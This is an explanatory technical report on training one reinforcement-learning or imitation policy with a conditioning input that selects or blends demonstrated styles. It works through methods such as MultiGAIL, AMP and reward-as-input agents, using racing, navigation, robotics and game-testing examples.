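# Steering One Trained Policy Between Demonstrated Behaviours with a Conditioning Input

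## What it means to steer a trained policy with an extra input

In machine learning, a policy is the function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Most training methods produce a policy that behaves in one way. To make a policy steerable with a conditioning input, the designer trains a single policy on several behaviours and gives it an extra input. After training, a user sets that input to select one behaviour or mix them, without changing the network's weights. Researchers have used this technique to set how aggressively a drone flies, to choose which weapon a game character favours and to vary how tightly a robot folds.

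### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning*, recorded people driving a car towards a goal in a racing game. They drove either carefully, accelerating sparingly and following a smooth path, or recklessly, holding the accelerator down and zigzagging. These recordings are called demonstrations. Each of the two sets contains about 10,000 samples, and each sample pairs a state s (the car's speed, the direction of the goal and the objects nearby) with the action a that the driver took (how far to accelerate and steer). A policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

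One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning. The agent acts by trial and error, receives a number called a reward at each step, and training adjusts the policy so that the expected total over an episode (one run from start to finish) becomes as large as possible. The total usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ just below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 is worth 0.84. A car with this reward therefore learns to hurry. The reward does not measure how smoothly the car steers, and a formula for "careful" is hard to write by hand.

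Imitation learning replaces the formula with examples. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, "collectively referred to as the expert". The aim is to reproduce what the expert does and, in general, not to improve on it. That aim is clear enough with one demonstrator but unclear when two demonstrators disagree.

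Suppose that at the entrance to a bend the careful driver eases off and the reckless driver accelerates, and that a designer pools the recordings without marking who was driving. A policy that outputs a single action and minimises its squared error will settle on the average, a moderate throttle that neither driver used. A policy that outputs probabilities can do better. The best fit to the pooled data is

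π(a | s) = p(careful | s) · π_careful(a | s) + p(reckless | s) · π_reckless(a | s),

where p(careful | s) is the share of the recordings of state s that came from the careful driver. Each action is now one that somebody took. But the policy draws afresh at every step, so the car may ease off at one moment and accelerate at the next. In some states the problem shrinks by itself, since a car already at full speed was probably in the reckless driver's hands. Even then the user has no say in which driver the car resembles.

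### The conditioned policy

The remedy is to keep the missing fact and hand it to the policy as an input:

π(a | s, c).

For the racing car, the conditioning input c can be a pair of numbers, with (1, 0) for careful and (0, 1) for reckless. In the simplest form of training, each recorded state-action pair (s, a) carries its label c, and the network learns to predict the action from the state and label together. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) trains a policy this way for robots that people operate remotely. It uses the operator's identity as the label, so that a user can steer the deployed policy towards one operator's style. Style here means how an agent carries out a task, rather than what the task is. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) compare it to an adverb that modifies a verb.

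A user can steer the policy with c in four ways. The simplest is to select a demonstrated behaviour by setting c to (1, 0) for a whole race. The user can also switch behaviours during an episode, for example from careful to reckless on the last straight. Training need not include such switches. Capobianco's team held the style fixed within each training episode, and their game character still changed weapons, on average, less than a second after a new request. A third use is to blend the two styles with a setting such as (0.5, 0.5). Finally, the user can try to go beyond what the drivers showed, with a setting like (0, 1.5) for a car more reckless than the reckless driver.

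The recordings fix the right answer for (1, 0) and (0, 1), at least in the states that the drivers visited, but no recording shows what (0.5, 0.5) should look like. Half careful might mean moderate throttle everywhere, caution in the bends and full speed on the straights, or a careful first half of the race. Which of these defensible readings the car follows, if any, depends on the training method and the network. The same is true of (0, 1.5), where more of a style may also be physically impossible or cause a crash.

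### Other ways to get several behaviours

A designer could instead train one policy per behaviour. This avoids confusion between styles and is sensible when there are two of them and nobody wants a mixture. But it scales badly, because twenty styles at ten strengths each would take 200 policies, and continuously adjustable strength would take infinitely many. A single conditioned policy can perform nearly as well as separate ones. Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022), in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, trained a policy to fly a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) through a series of gates, with an input that caps the thrust and so regulates how aggressively it flies. Its performance was within 2% of that of policies each trained for one fixed level, and the real drone reached 60 km/h. They also warn that simply adding an input to a learned policy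 may not give the desired performance, so how the network takes in the input matters a good deal.

Another option is to keep the separate policies and combine them at run time. Policy Fusion, which Ahlberg and colleagues compare with their own method, runs one model per style at every step and merges the results. It offers only one level of blending and works only when the actions form a discrete list. Combining separate policies lets a designer add a style later without changing the others, but the computation required grows with the number of styles.

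A designer can also change the network's weights by training it further on new demonstrations. This is the most powerful alternative because it can teach behaviour that the original data lacked. But it is slow and needs new data each time, so it can't help a driver who wants the car to drive more calmly before the next corner.

The word "steering" covers more than conditioning inputs. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a paper on robot policies that take images and written instructions, uses it for any technique that controls the outputs of a generative model. It distinguishes training a policy to be steerable from steering a finished policy that wasn't trained for it, for example by favouring outputs that score well with a separate classifier. Conditioning inputs belong to the first kind, because the designer has to choose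 the input before training starts.

### From parameterised skills to styles

An early form of the idea did change the policy's weights for each task, computing them from a description of the task. In *Learning Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2012) considered a football-playing agent that must kick with varying force towards varying places, including combinations of force and target it has never tried. Learning a separate policy for every kick is infeasible, so they proposed learning good policies for a few tasks and then fitting a function Θ that maps a task description τ to the policy's parameters. In this report's notation, the agent acts by π_Θ(τ)(a | s).

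Their test was a simulated arm throwing darts at targets on the walls and ceiling of a room. Two numbers describe a target's position, and 37 parameters describe the policy. When they trained policies for 60 random targets, the parameters mostly changed smoothly with the target's position, but they jumped for targets roughly above the arm. There, a small change in the target could require an abrupt change in behaviour, because throws to the left and throws to the right are different kinds of movement. The method had to find these two families of throws and fit each separately.

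In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) made the goal an input to the value function instead of encoding it in the parameters. An ordinary value function V(s) estimates the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, for a single goal. Their version, V(s, g; θ), also takes the goal g as input and uses one set of weights θ for all goals. With the corresponding function Q(s, a, g), which also takes the action a, the agent can act by choosing the action with the highest value for the current goal.

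Why should such a function work for a goal that was absent from training? Imagine a table with a row for every state, a column for every goal and a value in each cell. If the goals have much in common, the table contains far fewer independent facts than cells. Schaul's team approximated it by giving each state a short vector φ(s) and each goal a short vector ψ(g), so that the product of the two reproduces the value:

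V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g).

They then trained one network to compute φ from the state and another to compute ψ from the goal. For a new goal, the second network computes a vector that can be combined with φ to give a value in every state.

The tests used small mazes, scored so that random behaviour gets 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. When the researchers trained the function on a random half of the goals, it performed well enough to be useful on the other half. They also trained it on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth, where it scored 24%, give or take 8, which is clearly better than chance but far from competent. They attribute the success with the random half to similar goals having similar descriptions and to the training goals being spread over the whole space. The four-room test lacked that spread, since no training goals were in the fourth room.

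A policy can take a goal as input much as a value function can. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a policy that receives the current state and goal at every step, with the goal fixed for the whole episode. Murphy writes this policy as π(a | s, g) and notes that some call it a universal policy. If we replace g with a more general input c, which can represent either a destination or a way of getting there, the policy becomes π(a | s, c).

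Current work uses it in that wider sense. Capobianco and colleagues, at Sony, build directly on universal value functions to condition on styles in two commercial video games and a simulated walking humanoid. In robotics, *TacStyle* (2026) applies a learned representation of styles to wiping and folding. A language model, given labels for only the two extreme styles, translates the user's words into a setting. With the same two labels, a policy that took the words directly had the largest style errors of all the methods compared, but it came close to *TacStyle* when every style in the data had a label. How well a policy produces an in-between style on request thus depends a good deal on how c represents the styles, not only on whether the policy has an input for them.

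### Three kinds of novelty

A conditioned policy is useful mainly because it can respond to requests and circumstances that its training did not cover. Engineers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the training data, but the term covers several problems. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that generalisation is a class of problems and that a method that helps with one problem may harm another. For a policy π(a | s, c), three kinds of novelty need separate tests.

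The value of c may be one that was not used in training. If training used only (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.7, 0.3) is an interpolation, a setting between trained values, and (0, 1.5) is an extrapolation, a setting beyond them. The maze results suggest that extrapolation can be much harder than interpolation. A value can also be used in training without any demonstration of the corresponding behaviour. Ahlberg's team sampled fractional settings throughout training, so their policy had received blended settings as inputs, although no human driver had demonstrated a blend.

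The policy may face a new situation, such as a hairpin on a track that appears in none of the recordings. The car can then fail by leaving the road or by taking the bend in the wrong style, and a test that counts only finished races would miss the second failure. In a milder case, the state and the request are both familiar but their pairing is new, for example because the careful driver took the hairpin many times and the reckless driver never did. Schaul and colleagues tested such gaps by leaving cells empty in their table of states and goals. In one experiment the function generalised well, though not optimally, as long as training covered about a quarter of the possible pairs.

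A user may combine requests in a way that did not occur in training. This requires a policy with more than one conditioning input, such as one for saving tyres and another for overtaking, that were varied only separately during training. The untried football kick is an example, since it combines a known force and a known target that the agent has not yet used together. Requests can also conflict. A driver cannot spare the tyres while cornering at the limit of their grip, and no amount of training data can determine what the policy should do when asked for both.

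A user who moves the conditioning input from careful to reckless expects intermediate settings to produce driving between the two styles, each further step to make the driving a little more reckless, and the car to still reach the goal. Ahlberg and colleagues note that even the first expectation can fail, since a setting of (0.5, 0.5) does not guarantee an even mixture of the two styles. When does changing the input meet these expectations?

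## Learning several demonstrated styles in one policy

The answer depends first on what training rewards. Ahlberg and colleagues trained their racing car with their 2023 method, MultiGAIL (Multimodal Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), which builds on generative adversarial imitation and adversarial motion priors. During training, the conditioning input also sets how much reward the agent earns for resembling each demonstrator. Later systems have changed several parts of MultiGAIL, but its reward is simple enough to work out by hand.

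### Turning demonstrations into a reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, fits a policy directly to recorded state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that it tends to need a lot of data because errors compound. A car that strays slightly from the demonstrated line reaches states that the driver never visited. The policy hasn't learned how to act there, so the car strays further. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, but many of its algorithms are slow because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they revise the reward.

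Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains the reward and the policy side by side. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state-action pair and estimates whether it came from the demonstrations or from the policy. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these records from the demonstrations more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

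If D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the demonstrations, a common choice of reward is

r = −log(1 − D(s, a)).

If the discriminator assigns a pair a probability of 0.5 of coming from the demonstrator, the reward is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the reward is 2.30.

Ho and Ermon describe the target of this process with the occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

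which is how often, with discounting, the policy reaches state s and takes action a there. They prove that an ideal version of GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's. The agent therefore has to match where the driver went as well as what the driver did there. A car that leaves the line loses reward, so it learns to come back.

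In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL matched the expert on the hardest one, controlling a humanoid body, with every amount of demonstration data tried. Behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on that task, although it needed less data than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL needs few demonstrations, but training it took about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert from a known reward.

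### Adversarial motion priors

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, adapted GAIL to animated characters that obey simulated physics. An adversarial motion prior is their name for a discriminator trained on motion clips. They add its reward to a second one for the task:

r = w_G · r_G + w_S · r_S.

The task reward r_G might be for walking to a target, and the style reward r_S for walking like a zombie. Both rewards had a weight of 0.5 in the task experiments. Motion clips record poses but not the forces that produced them, so this discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input instead of states and actions.

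Peng's team also changed the discriminator's training. Instead of a probability, it learns to output a score of 1 for demonstrated motion and −1 for the policy's, by minimising the squared error

E_demo[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²].

The style reward is then

r_S = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²].

A score of 1 earns 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75 and a score of −1 earns nothing. If p_demo and p_policy are the frequencies of some motion in the two sources, the score that minimises the error is

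D = (p_demo − p_policy) / (p_demo + p_policy).

A score of 0 therefore means that the motion is equally common in both. A perfect imitator of a single style would get a score of 0 and a reward of 0.75 at every step. Peng's team added a gradient penalty, which discourages the score from changing steeply around the demonstrated data. Performance fluctuated widely during training without this penalty, and they found it the most important of the components they tested.

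A simulated humanoid trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running clips learned to pick the gait that suited its target speed. It achieved 0.90 of the maximum task reward, compared with 0.46 when trained only on walking clips and 0.63 when trained only on running clips. But the policy chooses the gait itself, so a user cannot ask it to jog at a walking pace. Peng's team also warn that, given many varied clips, the policy tends to imitate only a few, a failure known as mode collapse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that a policy trained with GAIL on mixed demonstrations instead averages the strategies into behaviour that matches none of the experts.

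### One discriminator for each style

Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, gave each style its own discriminator and added a policy input that selects the style. Their four-legged, wheeled robot learned to walk, duck under a table and stand up on its hind legs. The policy that learned all three skills needed about 300 more rounds of training to stand up than one trained only for that skill, but it eventually stood up just as well. Only one style was active at a time, so the policy never trained on a blend of styles.

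MultiGAIL replaces the switch with a vector of weights, α, that has one number per style. A round of training goes as follows.

1. Before each episode, the program draws every weight at random from a fixed set of fractions between 0 and 1. The policy receives these weights throughout the episode.
2. At each step, every discriminator Dᵢ scores the same state-action pair. The style reward is the weighted sum r_S = Σᵢ αᵢ · max[0, 1 − 0.25(Dᵢ(s, a) − 1)²].
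3. The program adds the task reward, for example for reaching the goal. Ahlberg's team set w_G and w_S to 1, so r = r_G + r_S.
4. Each discriminator trains on its own demonstrations and on a batch of the policy's recent experience, using the AMP loss with its gradient penalty.
5. The policy trains on the total reward by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard algorithm makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how far a single update can move the policy.

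The policy receives α, but the discriminators do not. Because α determines which behaviour is rewarded, the policy gets the most reward by acting differently under different weights, and so it learns to vary its behaviour with α.

In step 4, all the discriminators get the same batch, whatever style the policy was supposed to follow. Vollenweider's team instead trained each discriminator only on episodes that requested its style. Suppose that the policy has learned careful and reckless driving perfectly, that the two never overlap and that each makes up half of the batch. Careful actions are then twice as frequent in the careful demonstrations as in the batch, so the careful discriminator scores them at 1/3, for a reward of 0.89. It scores reckless actions at −1, for a reward of 0. If it trained only on careful episodes, both the demonstrations and the policy's episodes would contain only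 careful driving, so nothing in its training data would constrain its score for a reckless action. This does no harm when the policy switches between styles, because the careful discriminator never scores reckless driving, but in a blend every discriminator scores every action. Ahlberg's team say the shared batch makes MultiGAIL more robust, which is plausible, but they did not test it against the alternative.

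### What a blended request rewards

Suppose a user sets the careful weight to 0.5 and the reckless weight to 1.

| Action resembles | Careful score | Reckless score | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful driver only | 1 | −1 | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5 |
| The reckless driver only | −1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Each driver in part | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.125 |

An action that partly resembles both drivers earns more than one that fully resembles either, because the reward formula is curved. A fall in the score from 1 to 0 lowers the reward by only 0.25, while a fall from 0 to −1 lowers it by 0.75. If the reward rose in a straight line instead, the intermediate action would earn 0.75 and the policy would earn more by being purely reckless.

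Such an intermediate action may not exist. A moderate throttle might score moderately well with both driving discriminators, but a game character either jumps or doesn't. The scores also change during training. As the policy takes the intermediate action more often, the action makes up more of the policy's batch, and both discriminators lower its score.

These figures assume that scores run from −1 to 1, the target range of the loss. The paper also describes a sigmoid output layer, which would confine the scores to between 0 and 1. Each discriminator would then give a reward of at least 0.75, however poor the resemblance. With the same weights, a purely reckless action with scores of 0 and 1 would receive 1.375, and an action that scores 0.5 on both would receive about 1.41. The intermediate action still receives more, but by a much smaller margin, and every action receives at least 1.125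 regardless of its style.

The overall size of the weights also matters because it sets how much style counts relative to the task reward. Settings of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) give the same ratio of styles, but the second gives style twice as much weight relative to the task. Suppose cutting a corner gains 0.3 in task reward and loses 0.2 from each discriminator's reward before weighting. At (0.5, 0.5), the car loses 0.2 in style reward and gains 0.1 overall, so it should cut the corner. At (1, 1), it loses 0.4 in style reward and 0.1 overall, so it should keep to the line. A user who wants to change only the mixture has to hold the sum of the weights constant.

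*StyleLoco* (2025) combined a humanoid robot's normal walking controller with recordings of a limp. The more faithfully the robot limped, the less accurately it followed movement commands. The discriminator weights controlled this trade-off.

### How well the single styles came out

Ahlberg's team tested MultiGAIL in two games. The Racing Game takes place on a forest track, and the policy outputs continuous values for steering and acceleration. In the Navigation Game, a character crosses an open city towards a goal, choosing among nine actions such as moving forward, jumping, rotating and sidestepping. People demonstrated three styles of reaching the goal, with about 20,000 samples each. The character hops towards the goal in the jump style, keeps turning left and right in the zigzag style, and sidesteps as it advances in the strafe style.

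For the first test, they set one weight to 1 and the others to 0, ran 30 episodes and compared the policy's distribution of actions with the demonstrator's. They did the same for separate AMP policies, each trained on one style. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Style | KL, MultiGAIL | KL, AMP | Wasserstein, MultiGAIL | Wasserstein, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3.75 | 19.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
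| Reckless | 3.40 | 4.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Jump | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Zigzag | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Strafe | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the Navigation Game, the single policy did about as well as the three specialists. In the Racing Game, it mostly did better, which is surprising because each specialist had only one style to learn. Ahlberg's team suggest that having to satisfy several discriminators protects the policy from mode collapse.

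The evidence for an advantage is thin. The largest gap, for careful driving, is in the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes very large when an action common in one distribution is almost absent from the other. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, slightly favours AMP for the same style. The results have no error ranges. All these measures also pool actions over whole episodes, so a character that jumps as often as the demonstrator, but in the wrong places, could still score well. It is safer to conclude that one policy can learn several styles without obvious loss.

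### How well the blends came out

In the second test, the team varied the weights and again ran 30 episodes per setting. More weight on the careful style narrowed the car's steering range and reduced its acceleration, while more weight on the reckless style did the opposite. With some blends, the car still steered recklessly but accelerated in a more controlled way. According to the team, changing the weights did not reduce the agent's general performance.

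For the Navigation Game, they report correlations between each weight and the use of each action. Their tables number the styles in different orders, so names are safer than indices:

| Weight on | Jumping | Sidestepping | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump style | 0.65 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Strafe style | −0.53 | 0.62 | −0.38 |
| Zigzag style | −0.13 | −0.23 | 0.64 |

Each weight increases the action that belongs to its style and reduces the other two. The weights therefore steer behaviour in the right direction, but only loosely. The correlation of 0.65 between the jump weight and jumping means that a straight-line relation accounts for about 42% of the variation in jumping. Some of the rest comes from the other two weights, which reduce jumping.

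When all three reward weights were set to 0.3, some styles were stronger than others in the blend. Rewards with equal weights can still differ in how easy they are to earn.

The team were also surprised by what happened when both style weights were 0. They expected random actions, because the agent would have no reward to shape its behaviour, but the car drove in roughly the average of the two styles. Users therefore can't get a neutral driver by setting both weights to 0. The team's expectation doesn't fit their own formula, which keeps the task reward when the style weights are 0, so a policy trained at this setting would still have had an incentive to head for the goal. The team left open why the car drove in an average style, but one possible explanation is that nothing at this setting pushed the policy away from behaviour the shared network had learned at the others.

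### Fusing separate policies

Ahlberg's team compared their blends with Policy Fusion, which combines policies after training. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021), in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to add a behaviour to a finished game character without training it again. They start with a main policy π₀ and train small sub-policies, for example one that only knows how to use a new object. They tried averaging the action probabilities, multiplying them and switching to a sub-policy when it was sufficiently certain. The rule that worked best was a weighted average:

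π_f(a | s) = H · π₀(a | s) + (1 − H) · π_k(a | s).

Here π_k is the sub-policy that is most certain in the current state, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the formula to be a weighted average, H must range from 0, when the sub-policy gives one action all the probability, to 1, when it gives every action the same probability. If a sub-policy with nine actions gives jumping a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, H is about 0.24 and the sub-policy gets 76% of the weight. When its probabilities are close to equal, nearly all the weight goes to the main policy.

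After the team used this rule to add two sub-policies to a character in a dungeon game, it won more than 70% of its fights against the original. Results were less consistent when the team added styles. They could make an all-round fighter behave like a warrior, but their imitation of an archer remained imperfect. Training a sub-policy took about 6 hours, compared with about 66 for the main policy, but the method needs more computation at run time. Users also can't adjust how much each policy contributes, because the entropy rule sets the proportions according to the policies' certainty.

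For a fair comparison, Ahlberg's team ran MultiGAIL at full weight for every requested style. The table gives their figures for how much each agent used the characteristic actions.

| Requested styles | MultiGAIL: jump, sidestep, rotate | Policy Fusion: jump, sidestep, rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Jump and strafe | 0.04, 0.08, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Strafe and zigzag | 0.00, 0.13, 0.38 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.16 |
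| Jump and zigzag | 0.40, 0.01, 0.21 | 0.18, 0.00, 0.11 |
| All three | 0.05, 0.13, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.03, 0.08 |

They conclude that MultiGAIL combines the styles better and more robustly. It kept some of every requested style, whereas Policy Fusion did not strafe at all when set to combine jumping and strafing. This may be because of the entropy rule. The rule suits a specialist that is certain only occasionally, but a policy for a complete style may be certain nearly everywhere and crowd out the other style. MultiGAIL's blends are still far from even, and how much of a style the user gets depends heavily on what it is combined with. Jumping reached 0.40 with zigzag but only 0.04 with strafe, although its weight was 1 in both cases.

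*Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) addresses this kind of dominance. The method combines a policy for the task with one for a user's preference by taking the square root of the product of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Because of the square root, fusing two identical policies changes nothing. In a small navigation task, the preference was to visit a certain region on the way to a target. When the policies were combined in fixed proportions, the agent spent an average of 3.8 steps in the region and reached the target only 60% of the time, because it kept going back to the region.

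They adjust the preference policy's temperature during the episode. That policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the estimated value of an action and T the temperature, so a high T flattens the probabilities and weakens the policy's influence. The method keeps a running total of how well the agent has satisfied the preference, raising T when the total passes a threshold and lowering it when the total falls short. With this adjustment, the agent spent 1.5 steps in the region and always reached the target. In a highway simulation, it drove in the preferred lane for 30 of 50 steps, compared with 11 for the task policy alone, and its score fell only from 40.3 to 39.3. The feedback came from a program that counted how often each run met the preference, so the method has not been tested on real users' less consistent judgements. MultiGAIL has no such rule,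 so its weights stay where the user sets them even if the agent has already done enough of the behaviour that one of them encourages.

### Later work

Researchers have since disagreed about whether each style needs its own discriminator. Huang, Xie and Li (2025), in *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors*, argue that separate discriminators take too much computation and memory as skills multiply, and often fail to teach smooth transitions. They use one discriminator, which takes the requested skill as an input and scores how closely a movement resembles demonstrations of that skill. Another network predicts the skill from the movement alone, and the policy gets extra reward when the prediction is correct. Their four-legged robot learned several gaits, including trotting and bounding, and could switch between them while moving.

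*SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) returns to separate discriminators, for a humanoid robot that plays football. Its style reward is a weighted sum like MultiGAIL's, but the weights always add up to 1. This removes the ambiguity between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) and rules out the all-zero setting. SkillX blends skills only briefly, while the robot changes from one to another, and leaves those moments out of the discriminators' training because the movement is not a clean example of either skill. It also estimates future reward separately for each skill, because the same position can be good for a shot and poor for a dribble, whereas MultiGAIL uses a single estimate.

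In simulation, this policy completed 81.7% of trials in which it had to trap the ball, dribble past three waypoints and shoot, while a baseline resembling Huang's method completed none. The separate discriminators do not seem to explain most of this gap, since removing them in the team's ablations lowered success only to 79.3%. Success fell to 65.0% without the separate reward estimates and to 30.4% without a training schedule that gradually made the changes of skill more frequent. For switching between skills, at least, practice at switching seems to matter more than the number of discriminators. On the real robot, the policy completed six of ten attempts to dribble and then shoot, while standard AMP completed none.

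*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers a closer comparison with the racing car for blends that last. Its method learns a direction of change from each of several teacher models and adds these directions to a base driving model at strengths the user chooses. As the strength of an aggressive style rose from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, a measure of assertiveness went from 0.47 to 0.53, 1.50, 2.78 and 3.24. Assertiveness increased at every step, but very unevenly, with almost no change in the first quarter of the range. Mixing styles can also work better than using any one alone. The best blend reached 0.954 on a general driving score, compared with 0.947 for the best setting of any single style.

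Ahlberg's team designed MultiGAIL for game developers, who now have options that require no demonstrations of each style. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains one policy for many game characters and conditions it on written descriptions of their personalities. In a test with 50 designer-written descriptions in a different language from the training set, 43 characters had at least one action that fitted the description among their three most likely. Twenty-two (44%) had at least two, compared with about 9% by chance. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) sets a play style through instructions in a text file that a general-purpose AI agent reads, such as to avoid combat or gather resources. The paper does not claim to reproduce how people actually play, which recorded demonstrations capture directly.

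## Other ways to give the input its meaning

In the method of Ahlberg and colleagues, each weight in the conditioning input scales a reward for resembling one demonstrator, so the designer has to decide in advance which styles matter and collect separate recordings of each. That isn't always possible, because a studio still building a game has few players to record, and an archive of old games may contain many styles that nobody has sorted. Designers can instead write the rewards by hand, compute style labels from existing recordings, or train a network to find the styles.

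### Weights on hand-written rewards

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2021), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, trained a policy without any demonstrations. Their method, CARI, comes from the game company Ubisoft. They tested it in a turn-based shooter in which three heroes have ten turns to defeat five enemies. The designer lists events, such as stabbing an enemy or winning the game, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

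R = Σᵢ rᵢ · θᵢ(s).

Here θᵢ(s) measures event i, and the coefficient rᵢ sets its weight. As in MultiGAIL, the program draws new coefficients at random before each training episode and gives them to the policy as input. The designer chooses the range of each coefficient, for example −1 to 3 for stabbing and 0 to 20 for winning. After training, the user sets the style by choosing the seven coefficients.

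The researchers compared CARI with seven specialists, each trained on one fixed set of coefficients. CARI took 15 hours to train, and the specialists took 105 hours in total. With the coefficients for a sniper, CARI averaged 12.4 shots and 0.4 stabs per game, while the specialist averaged 12.2 shots and 1.3 stabs. With the coefficients for a tightly grouped team, CARI won 72% of its games and the specialist won 44%. The specialist earned a reward for closeness at the end of every turn, and it often let the game run out in a draw. But CARI's heroes stood an average of 4.8 cells apart, compared with 3.0 for the specialist's, so some of the extra wins may have come from following the style less strictly.

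A coefficient sets what an event is worth, but how often the event happens also depends on the other coefficients and on the level, as CARI's results show. The coefficient for stabbing was 50% higher in the style that aims to inflict damage than in the grouped style, yet the heroes stabbed less often, 7.4 times per game instead of 8.1, partly because their games ended sooner. The grouped and scattered styles differ only in the coefficient for the distance between heroes, but switching from grouped to scattered also reduced shots from 10.9 to 9.0 per game.

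A designer may know that a certain kind of player stabs six times per game, but CARI provides no way to predict which coefficients will produce six stabs, let alone six stabs together with that player's usual number of shots. The team acknowledge that choosing coefficients for human-like play is an unsolved problem. One remedy they suggest is to train another model to predict the coefficients from observed behaviour.

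### Measured targets

The same researchers took a more direct route the following year. In *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (2022), they replaced the coefficients with targets for five measured quantities, including shots per turn and stabs per turn. This method, CARMI, expresses each target relative to what human players did on the same level:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

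where x is the measured quantity and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation among the players. A target of 0 asks for average behaviour. If the players' values follow a bell curve, a target of −1.96 for shots asks the agent to shoot as rarely as the 2.5% of players who shoot least.

Relative targets make the policy useful for testing new levels. An agent told to shoot more than most players do has to adapt to the level, so the designer can use its shot count to predict how many shots such players would fire there. If the agent is instead told to shoot twice, it will do so if it can, and the designer learns only that two shots are possible.

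At each step, the agent earns a reward equal to the reduction in the distance d between its behaviour so far and the target. At the end of the episode, the program subtracts the distance that remains. The total is therefore

(d₀ − d_T) − d_T,

where d₀ is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end. An agent that starts 2 units from the target and finishes 0.3 away earns 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

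CARMI needs some human data, but only totals for each game, which came from 25 players on seven levels. On these levels, CARMI's distribution of behaviour was closer to the players' than CARI's was, with a KL divergence of 6.69 instead of 9.34. On two new levels, this advantage disappeared (9.74 for CARMI and 9.38 for CARI). The agent's win rate did predict how difficulty would change. The players won 88% of games on the training levels and 95% on the new ones, and the agent's share rose from 68% to 74%. One group of players found the new levels harder, and the agent imitating that group also won less. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there were only two new levels and the error ranges were wide, especially for that group.

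Cilan and Özgövde (2026), in *UBCL*, use targets without any human data. In their game, two teams of two players score by collecting coins, by collecting diamonds (which are worth more but lie near dangerous characters) and by killing opponents. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe a player's behaviour: the share of the score from each of the three sources, the total score, the average distance from the teammate and the proportion of the map visited. The program draws a random target b* for each player at the start of each episode. The policy observes both this target and its own current measurements b, and its reward at step t is

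rₜ = λ · (‖bₜ₋₁ − b*‖ − ‖bₜ − b*‖) / ‖b*‖.

The bars denote the length of a vector, and λ is a constant set to 10. Because the measurements start at zero, the initial distance from the target is ‖b*‖, and a player who hits the target exactly earns a total of 10 whatever the target is. Without the division, a player could earn three times as much reward for a target of length 1.5 as for one of length 0.5, and training would favour extreme styles.

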